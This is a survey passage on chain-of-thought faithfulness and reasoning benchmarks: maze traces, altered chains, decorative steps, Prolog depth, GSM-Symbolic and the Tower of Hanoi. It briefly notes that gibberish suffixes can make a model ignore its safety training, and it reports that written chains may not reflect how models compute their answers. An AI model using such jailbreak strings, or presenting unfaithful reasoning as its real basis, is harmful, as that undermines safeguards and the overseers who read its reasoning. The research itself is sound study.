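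Neither Zhou's nor Kambhampati's definition of reasoning requires the chain to be faithful. Zhou's requires only intermediate tokens. Kambhampati's requires that those tokens lead logically to the solution, which they can do even if the network found the answer another way. The findings do weaken Bubeck's argument that a model reasons as a human would and that anyone can see this by looking at its chain of thought, because a model may write a humanlike chain but compute the answer very differently.

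## Must the written steps be valid for the answer to be right?

If one line of a resolution proof does not follow, the proof no longer guarantees anything that depends on that line. The conclusion may still be true, but a reader needs some other reason to believe it. A chain of thought can also contain an invalid step and end in the right answer, as in the response that reversed the rule about loms and tarps. Researchers have tested whether valid steps matter for accuracy by training models on traces that a program can check and by altering the chains of existing models.

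### Checking search traces in mazes

Chains of thought in ordinary language are hard to check automatically. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 grid mazes. The training traces came from A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It gives each cell n a score,

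f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is the number of steps from n to the goal if there were no walls. In each round, A* moves the open cell with the lowest score to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbors to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal.

Suppose the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5). The start has g = 0 and h = 1 + 2 = 3, so the trace begins "create 1 3 c0 c3" and "close 1 3 c0 c3". If the neighboring cell (1, 4) is free, the trace continues "create 1 4 c1 c2", because that cell is one step from the start and two from the goal.

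Each training example consisted of a maze, the A* trace and the resulting path. Given a new maze, the model wrote a trace and then a path. A checker replayed the trace with its own open and closed lists and rejected it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that was not on the open list. It also rejected traces that never reached the goal or that implied a different path from the one the model gave. A program could check the path without the trace, because a path counted as right if it led from start to goal through free, adjacent cells, even if it was not the shortest.

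Valmeekam and colleagues used two main kinds of maze: loop-free mazes, in which only one path connects any two cells, and mazes with randomly placed walls. A model trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes found a correct path through 79.9% of new ones, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. The model trained and tested on mazes with random walls found a correct path through 56.2% of them, and 81.1% of those paths came with a valid trace. The researchers conclude that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct path, because some correct paths came without one.

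That is a demanding standard. Their figures for the random-wall model, pooled over five kinds of test maze, imply that nearly all valid traces came with a correct path, compared with about a tenth of flawed ones. The checker creates part of this link because it counts a trace as flawed if it doesn't match the path. Even so, at this stage of training, a flawed trace was a strong sign that the path was wrong.

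The link weakened on harder problems. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes whose A* traces are 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, the model found a correct path 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of those paths had valid traces. On mazes with A* traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the figures fell to 16.2% and 51.8%. A program that runs A* follows the same rules however long the search is, so the model had not fully learned the algorithm.

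### Traces from the wrong maze

The researchers then trained models on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the trace from a different maze. These swapped traces still had the right format and described real searches.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Right paths, same kind of maze | Right paths, unfamiliar cave-like mazes | Right paths with a valid trace, same kind of maze |
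|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Loop-free | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually did at least as well as those trained on correct ones. For random walls, the swapped-trace models kept their advantage when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting weights. So in this setting, the steps did not have to be valid for the answer to be right.

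The experiment does not show why irrelevant traces helped at all. Like the rows of dots discussed earlier, they may have given the network more positions at which to compute. Learning to write traces may also have taught the network how cells in a grid connect.

It also does not explain why correct traces did worse. One possibility is that a model trained on correct traces reads its path off a long search, so an error in the search will probably spoil the path. A model trained on swapped traces has learned to find the path without them, so an error in the trace does no harm. For random walls, about 31% of the correct-trace model's traces were malformed, against 4% of the swapped-trace model's.

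Mixing correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than using either kind alone. With 50,000 loop-free mazes, accuracy was 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. This fits the idea that a model can learn to rely on its traces or to ignore them, but performs worse when only some are relevant.

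### What reinforcement learning does to the traces

These models had learned by imitation, but developers usually train reasoning models further by rewarding right answers. Valmeekam and colleagues did this too, using DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero and ignoring the traces when assigning rewards.

Reinforcement learning largely removed the link between valid traces and right paths that imitation had established. For the random-wall model with correct traces, accuracy on the kind of maze it was trained on rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of right paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Over all five kinds of test maze, the figures imply that the share of flawed traces that came with a right path rose from a tenth to about half.

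Rewarding answers alone did not always make the steps worse. The loop-free model with correct traces also became more accurate, and about 98% of its correct paths still had valid traces. The loop-free model with swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy but wrote no valid traces.

### Answering questions after wrong steps

Mazes are unlike the questions people usually ask language models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test on pretrained models that answer questions about a text. One question was where a man worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The text listed several jobs, including one at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

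The correct trace gave the relation between the two periods as "during" and quoted the sentence about the museum. The wrong trace gave a different relation and quoted an irrelevant sentence, but the training example still ended with the museum. The researchers also trained models on questions and answers with no trace.

| Questions and model | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
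| Overlapping events, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping events, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping events, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Search queries, Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Search queries, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Short stories, Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Short stories, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

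Wrong traces led to better results than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse results in four, including the only one with a larger model. These results refute the claim that training on correct steps always gives the best answers, but they do not show that correctness is irrelevant. In three comparisons the models did best with no trace. When a model can find an answer without intermediate steps, errors in those steps have little effect on its accuracy.

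Bhambri and colleagues also report that, in models trained on wrong traces, trace accuracy had no statistically significant link to answer accuracy. They take this as confirmation that the two are independent, but failing to find a link does not prove that there is none. These models had also learned from examples that deliberately paired wrong steps with right answers.

### Length and difficulty

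People often take a long chain of thought as a sign that the model is doing more computation because the problem is harder. In the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues ranked the mazes by the length of the model's trace and again by the length of the A* trace. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

The rank correlation was 0.98 when the loop-free model solved loop-free mazes and 0.02 on mazes with random walls. The researchers also gave the model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, where A* needs very little search. The model solved five, and on many of the others it kept generating text until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

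The 0.98 could simply reflect imitation, since the model had learned from traces that were longer for harder mazes. Reasoning models do not usually copy traces of a prescribed length, so the length of their chains might track difficulty better. But Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the growing length of DeepSeek's chains during training is poor evidence that the model was learning to think. They say the training method spreads the final reward evenly over the tokens, which encourages longer responses whether or not the extra tokens help. De Varda and colleagues reported a correlation between the length of models' chains and the effort people need for the same problems, though other researchers dispute what it means.

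### The case against treating the tokens as reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues combine these findings into a broader argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers usually reward a model for its final answer, so nothing in training guarantees that the intermediate steps are valid.
2. When a program can check the steps, right answers often turn out to follow invalid ones.
3. Models can do as well after training on irrelevant or wrong traces as after training on correct ones, so the improvement need not come from what the traces mean.
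4. Phrases such as "aha" and "wait" are common in human writing, so a model may produce them by imitation.
5. No theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the answer, beyond the fact that they change its probability.

They conclude that a chain of thought may make sense to a reader only by coincidence, and they recommend checking the answer itself. In an experiment by members of the same group, people who could not verify an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the chain of thought or a summary of it.

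The argument is strong as a warning against trusting unchecked text, but weaker as an account of why the tokens help. The evidence for the second and third premises comes mostly from small models trained on special traces, and the question-answering results are mixed. The fifth premise also does not account for the theorems about transformers and circuits. In the construction by Li and colleagues, each token gives the value of a gate, and the answer depends on those values. This explains how meaningful steps can lead to an answer, but does not show that existing models work this way.

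As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of the chain as an addition to the prompt that a model has learned to write for itself. If T is the task and PA the addition, then PA is useful when

P(the model solves T, given T and PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

PA doesn't have to make sense to meet this condition. Other researchers have found strings of gibberish that make a model ignore its safety training when added to a prompt, so meaningless text can strongly affect what a model does. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the process resembles mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

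The proposal is explicitly speculative, and its condition is too broad to rule out reasoning, because a valid proof placed before the answer would also make a right answer more likely. To be an alternative to the view that models reason, the proposal would have to predict which added text helps, and in particular when a valid derivation helps no more than an invalid text of the same kind.

### From small models to large ones

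The maze models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and were not trained on any English text. The blogger Sean Goedecke, discussing a different study of small models, doubts that such toy examples support broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because he thinks reasoning probably requires language. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed also acknowledged that the failures of small models may not occur in the newest ones.

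Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model about twenty times larger, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with the A* traces written in English.

| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, same method as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Loop-free, second method | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Loop-free, long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
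| Cave-like | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

They describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the original model, which solved only 1.3% of the mazes in the first row. But training on paths alone improved it just as much. Correct traces beat swapped ones on every kind of maze, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on all but the last kind. So the most surprising finding from the small models, that an irrelevant trace is far better than none, did not carry over to this larger one.

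One weakness of the comparison is that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before and needed only to learn the answer format. Still, correct traces made a large difference on mazes with long corridors, and every correct path on those mazes came with a valid trace. The results from the small models show that a transformer can benefit from meaningless steps, but not that large models usually do.

### Cutting and altering the chains of existing models

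A researcher can change a chain that a model has written and see whether the model's answer changes, without training a new model. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* introduced two such tests in 2023. In one, the researchers cut the chain off partway and made the model answer immediately. In the other, they replaced a step with a mistaken one and let the model continue.

When a mistake in the chain led to a result that was not among the multiple-choice options, the model often picked the closest one, so it was evidently using the altered chain. But how much the answers depended on the chain varied widely between tasks. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) notes that larger models tended to be less faithful by these measures. A larger model may depend less on its chain to answer the same question.

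In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual steps affect a model's answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and recorded how much the probability of the original answer changed, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects.

Suppose that when the earlier steps are intact, changing a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.94. When the earlier steps are altered, changing it lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.205. The step can matter a lot when the earlier steps are wrong, which the first comparison alone would not show.

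On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those written by Kimi K2.6 scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps left accuracy mostly intact, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that readers should be careful with chains of thought because the chains may not be linked to the final output.

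The results support that caution, but they also show that some steps matter a great deal. Deduction programs can also derive many lines that the finished proof does not need, so a large share of dispensable steps does not distinguish models from these programs. A low score may also mean that the network detected the altered number and did not use it, as Kang and colleagues suspected in their study of addition.

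In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested which sentences in a chain of thought most affect the final answer. They stopped a model just before a given sentence and had it continue 100 times. They then compared the final answers when the model wrote that sentence with the final answers when it wrote one with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or questioned an earlier result affected the answers more than sentences that carried out calculations.

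In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and after that sentence it was much more likely to reach the right answer. It calculated 419,430, found that this takes 19 bits, which conflicted with its earlier result of 20, and rechecked its work. It then explained that 20 was one too many because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the zero at the front does not count.

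The experiment covered only 20 chains from one main model, all on problems the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For those chains, it is evidence that a sentence's content matters, because the alternatives differed in meaning. It does not show that the steps have to be valid. "Convert the number to decimal" is a plan rather than an inference, so it is neither valid nor invalid, and it helps by leading the model to a better calculation.

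### Recovering from inserted errors

Chain-of-thought differs most sharply from formal proof in experiments where a model reaches the right answer despite a bad step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the chains of nine open-weight reasoning models at five points and inserted material such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of a chain about another topic. They then had the model continue from there eight times, and counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

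In most cases the models recovered almost every time. One problem asked for a two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times its original value. After a passage about slavery and the American Civil War, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, it wrote that this was not quite right and set up the correct equation. The two strongest models still answered correctly more than 99% of the time after five wrong steps separated by some of their own text.

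Recovery took extra tokens. Unrelated text from Wikipedia made the chains more than three times as long on average, and a wrong step made them 41–68% longer, depending on its position. Expressions of doubt became more frequent right after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" after an interruption often improved recovery, by as much as 20 percentage points when an unrelated chain appeared early.

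Rewording a chain without changing its content lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did. The reworded chains contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. This sensitivity to style is another difference from symbolic deduction, because a formal proof checker would still accept a proof after any consistent change of names.

The experiment may overstate how robust the models are in general, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved and had another language model write the wrong steps. One of their printed examples of a wrong step is actually correct. It states that 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number, which is what the problem says and gives the right answer, 64.

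The ability to recover also seems to depend more on the model than on the text. When the strongest model continued a chain that the weakest had begun, it was robust on 97.1% of problems. The weakest model was robust on 67.1% when it continued the strongest model's chains, only slightly more than the 65.3% it reached with its own.

### Whether recovery is a sign of reasoning

Suppose a model is tracking the ball under the five cups and has written "5, 5, 4" after three swaps. Someone then changes the 4 to a 2. The remaining swaps would take a ball from place 2 to places 2, 4 and 4 in turn, so a model that continues from the 2 will answer 4. Every step it adds is valid, but its answer is wrong because the ball is actually at place 3.

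A model that answers 3 might have detected that the entry conflicts with the list of swaps and worked out the place again. If the corrected steps lead to the answer, the chain meets Kambhampati's standard for reasoning. But the model might also have computed the answer in its hidden activations without using the entries. In that case the written steps did not produce the answer, though the network may still have reasoned internally. Accuracy after an error would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show which one occurred.

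A resolution program would not recover from a false clause. It would derive whatever follows from the clause, and only a separate checker would detect the error. So although recovery improves reliability, it is not a sign that a model is deriving its answer from the preceding text.

The extra text and the expressions of doubt suggest that models often repair errors rather than merely ignore them. This evidence is imperfect, because a model also wrote "Wait" after a correct step written in another model's style, then decided that the step was right. The original question also stayed in the input in these experiments, so a model could always start again. A better test would make repair impossible by hiding the first three swaps. The false entry would then be the model's only information about where the ball was, and a model that reasons from the text should answer 4.

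## Do models keep following a rule when the wording, content or length changes?

Researchers can alter the question as well as the chain of thought. A deduction program derives the same conclusion regardless of what the words in its premises mean or how many irrelevant facts are added. If a model's accuracy falls when only these features change, the model is not reliably applying the same kind of rules.

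### Changes that logic ignores

Let r be a renaming that turns, say, every "vek" into "poodle" and keeps different names different. Then

r(Γ) ⊢ r(α) if and only if Γ ⊢ α

because an inference rule depends only on which symbols are the same. Adding a premise β also cannot cancel a conclusion:

if Γ ⊨ α, then Γ, β ⊨ α

Adding the premise that Pim is small may lengthen the search, but the premises still entail that Pim is a tarp.

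A researcher can therefore change the names in a problem, make the conclusion sound absurd, add an irrelevant fact or lengthen the proof, and see whether the model still answers correctly. A failure is more informative than a success, because a model that succeeds with one set of names may still fail with another.

A failure does not necessarily show that a model lacks the rule. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a reader of ordinary English may sensibly try to use a remark that a logician would call irrelevant. Longer proofs also offer more chances for error, so accuracy can fall with length even if the model has the rule.

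### Proofs about wumpuses

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT on problems much like the one about Pim. Their dataset, PrOntoQA, comes from a program that builds a small hierarchy of categories, picks a proof of one, three or five steps, and writes both in simple English. Some hierarchies used invented names such as "wumpus". Others used real names, with either true statements or mostly false ones such as "All mammals are cats". The English was regular enough for another program to translate the model's chain back into logic and check every step.

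In one example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, no carnivore is herbivorous, and carnivores are mammals. The question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. Once the model has written that Fae is a carnivore, it can write that Fae is not herbivorous, which answers the question. It can also write that Fae is a mammal, which is equally valid but does not help answer the question.

On five-step problems with invented names, 93.2% of the steps in the best model's chains followed strictly from earlier sentences, and 5.9% were invalid. When a proof failed, the model had usually first left the correct path by taking a valid step that didn't lead to the proof. The further it continued from that step, the less likely it was to return to the correct path, whereas a complete search eventually finds the proof.

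With true statements about real animals, the model did much better, and its accuracy did not drop between three and five steps. Saparov and He suggest that it used facts from its training to skip steps. Sentence order also affected accuracy, which fell to chance on five-step problems when the premises were in the reverse order of the proof.

### Longer proofs and newer models

Five steps no longer trouble leading models. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, extended the test to proofs 22 levels deep. Prolog is a programming language made of facts and rules. For example, the rule

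p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).

means that p holds of X and Y if q holds of Y and X, and s holds of X. To decide whether p(o1,o2) is true, a Prolog program replaces it with q(o2,o1) and s(o1), replaces those in turn, and continues until it reaches listed facts or finds one missing. Each conclusion in this benchmark has only one rule, so there are no wrong turnings of the kind that misled InstructGPT. Half the questions are unprovable because the researchers altered one fact.

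All eight models were almost perfectly accurate on shallow proofs. Beyond depth 10, accuracy for most of them fell towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16 but got only 67% right at depth 20. An ordinary Prolog interpreter answered even the largest problems correctly in half a second.

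The wrong answers were mostly "unprovable", which several models gave more often as the proofs got deeper. At depth 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrongly claimed that some condition had no support in 97 of the 100 provable questions. GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 questions unprovable at that depth, but the published summaries of its reasoning identified the missing fact for only 34 of them.

Deeper proofs also came with longer programs, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second experiment on four open-weight models. They asked questions of different depths about the same program, which left many rules and facts irrelevant to the shallow questions.

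| Depth of proof | Tokens in the original program | Accuracy with the original program | Accuracy with a program of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the model only has to check whether a fact is on the list. Irrelevant material alone reduced accuracy at that depth by about 14 percentage points, and greater depth reduced it further when the length stayed fixed.

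The results at the greatest depths are harder to interpret because limits on output length may have caused some of the failures. At depth 22 the typical program has 62,000 tokens, and the proof needs every rule and fact in it, so a full written derivation would probably be about as long. Most models could write at most 64,000 tokens. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might help. Even at depth 10, the Qwen3.5 models, which could write about 82,000 tokens, failed mainly because they ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

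Other benchmarks from 2026 also show accuracy falling with problem size, but at very different rates. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 remained nearly perfect as logic proofs got larger, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 declined somewhat more. Most of the next-best models fell below 40% on the longest problems. These are conditional accuracies, so they may overstate how many problems the models solve outright.

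*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical logical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model classified both correctly. The models were biased toward answering "satisfiable", and always giving that answer would be right for half the formulas but earn no credit under this scoring. Scores were close to perfect only for formulas with few variables. With 25 or more variables, models without reasoning training typically scored below 20%, and even the best reasoning models declined markedly.

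### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each with the same solution steps. They also made harder versions by adding clauses that changed the calculation, and other versions by adding a remark that should not affect the answer.

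In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly small. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | An irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
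| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in the questions had little effect on average accuracy, while changing the numbers had more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some models had seen the original questions in training, and concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

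The evidence from new names and numbers is weak because a set of 100 questions gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. A model that would get 90% of such questions right in the long run will typically score about three points above or below that on any one set because of sampling error. The original analysis treated the score on the 100 questions as exact. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drop in accuracy is not statistically significant under the assumptions of critics who allow for this uncertainty.

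Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open-weight models, using a statistical method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. Performance changed significantly for only eight models. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of the eight. For five of the eight, the effect stopped being significant under all four alternative prompts, which reworded the worked examples or asked for Python code.

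A calculator uses the same procedure for numbers of any size, so a model that fails on larger numbers is departing from an algorithm. But the model may have set up the right steps and made an arithmetic mistake, which is different from reproducing a memorized solution.

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of adding irrelevant remarks to questions. Those remarks lowered scores by far more than a small sample could explain, with GPT-4o losing 32 points. Giving models eight worked examples of the same question without the remark did not generally help, although some weaker models improved a great deal.

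Some of these questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers intend to donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation. Both o1 models left out the donated items, but the word "if" suggests that the donation affects the answer. Another question gives current prices and adds that they were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off the current prices, which no reasonable reading supports.

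These models date from 2024 or earlier. The results with long Prolog programs show that irrelevant material could still reduce accuracy in 2026, at least for open-weight models. However, a list of hundreds of rules is a different kind of distraction than a single misleading remark.

### Where chains help and solvers do better

In published tests, chain of thought has helped mainly with symbol manipulation, mathematics and logic, whereas a general method of reasoning should help with most questions that require reasoning. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of models with and without chain of thought from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

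They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, up to 95% of the improvement from chain-of-thought came from items with an equals sign in the question or response. Chain-of-thought hardly helped with common-sense questions, though people would say these require reasoning too.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues split the work into planning and execution. The model first translated the problem into a plan, written as a Python program or a set of logical formulas. It then either gave the answer immediately, worked through the plan in a chain of thought, or passed the plan to a Python interpreter or a logic solver. Working through the plan step by step helped much more than having the plan alone, and in most settings the interpreter or solver did better still.

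This fits the theory that intermediate tokens help by storing results for later steps. Sprague and colleagues call the chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. It is universal because a model can write a chain of thought about any subject, including those that have no solver.

They tested prompted chains, mostly from before reasoning models. The approximation has since become much better on short problems. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke found that adding a solver hardly improved the strongest models' results on such problems.

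Accuracy can still fall sharply on long computations. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on artificial problems of adjustable depth. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten problems at depth 15 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six. At depth 127, each solved three out of 100, and at depth 255, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one and Claude Opus 4.8 solved none. In one test, a model that could write, run and revise code solved 88% of problems (44 of 50), compared with 1% without tools.

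### Training a model on two operations

Nobody outside AI companies knows exactly what their models were trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a question is new to a model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Chengshuai Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on strings of letters.

One of the two main operations replaced each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. The other moved the first letter to the end. LAMP becomes YNZC under the first and AMPL under the second. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the chain of thought consisted of the string after each one.

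The models solved every problem when the test used combinations of steps they had seen in training. The researchers then trained a model on every combination except two letter shifts in a row, which turn LAMP into AMPL and then MPLA, and tested it on that one. The first step was always right, but the final answer was right in only 0.01% of cases. The models tended to follow the most similar combination they had seen.

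Models also gave right answers after wrong intermediate steps. Replacing each letter of LAMP and then moving the first letter to the end gives NZCY, and so does doing the two steps in the other order. Models trained on one order and tested on the other always gave the right answer but never the right intermediate string.

Models also did worse when the length or format changed. Those trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters because they added or dropped letters to make four. Inserting a token hurt performance more than deleting or changing one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that what looks like reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

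They also support this view with a theorem. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. If the loss on a problem lies between 0 and B, and there are n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The theorem allows the test loss to grow as the training and test distributions move apart, but it does not imply that the loss will grow. Suppose the maximum loss, B, is 1, all training strings have four letters and all test strings have five. Then Δ is 1 and the theorem's upper bound is above 2, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The same bound holds for a program that performs both operations perfectly. The case that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage therefore rests on the experiments.

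Those experiments show that a model can write perfect chains on familiar problems without learning a rule that extends to unfamiliar ones, but they don't show that this is true of every model. With only two operations and three training combinations, little in the data favors the general rule over a separate routine for each combination. Ye and colleagues trained a small model on far more varied word problems, and it solved problems that needed more steps than any in its training data.

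Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on their strings, so the effect is not confined to tiny models. They also found that adding about 0.015% of examples of a new combination was generally enough for a model to learn it quickly, which they take as further evidence that success depends on similar training examples. But a model that needs so few examples may have already learned the operations and needed only to learn to combine them in that way.

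### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about length began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

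To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, and in general 2ⁿ − 1. The puzzle gets long quickly without getting more complicated. A player can solve it by alternating between two actions: moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

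The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers change places; Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks; and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. A simulator checked every move the models proposed.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. On easy puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. R1 succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with eight disks and in none with nine.

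Three further findings made the collapse look like more than fatigue over a long list:

- As puzzles got harder, models at first wrote longer chains, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. This was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini.
- Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Models that only had to carry it out failed at about the same size.
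- Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but its first mistake with 12 disks came before move 50. It solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems. They suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them.

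### Replies and counter-replies

Days later, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment's results mostly reflected its design. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with writing most of the paper.

One objection concerned the length of the answers. A move takes about ten tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
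|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The models therefore could not solve towers of 13 or more disks. An early draft put the limit much lower because it assumed that the models had to repeat the whole list at every step. Lawsen corrected this and accepted that most models had failed well below the real limit. He then argued that models stop before they have to. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

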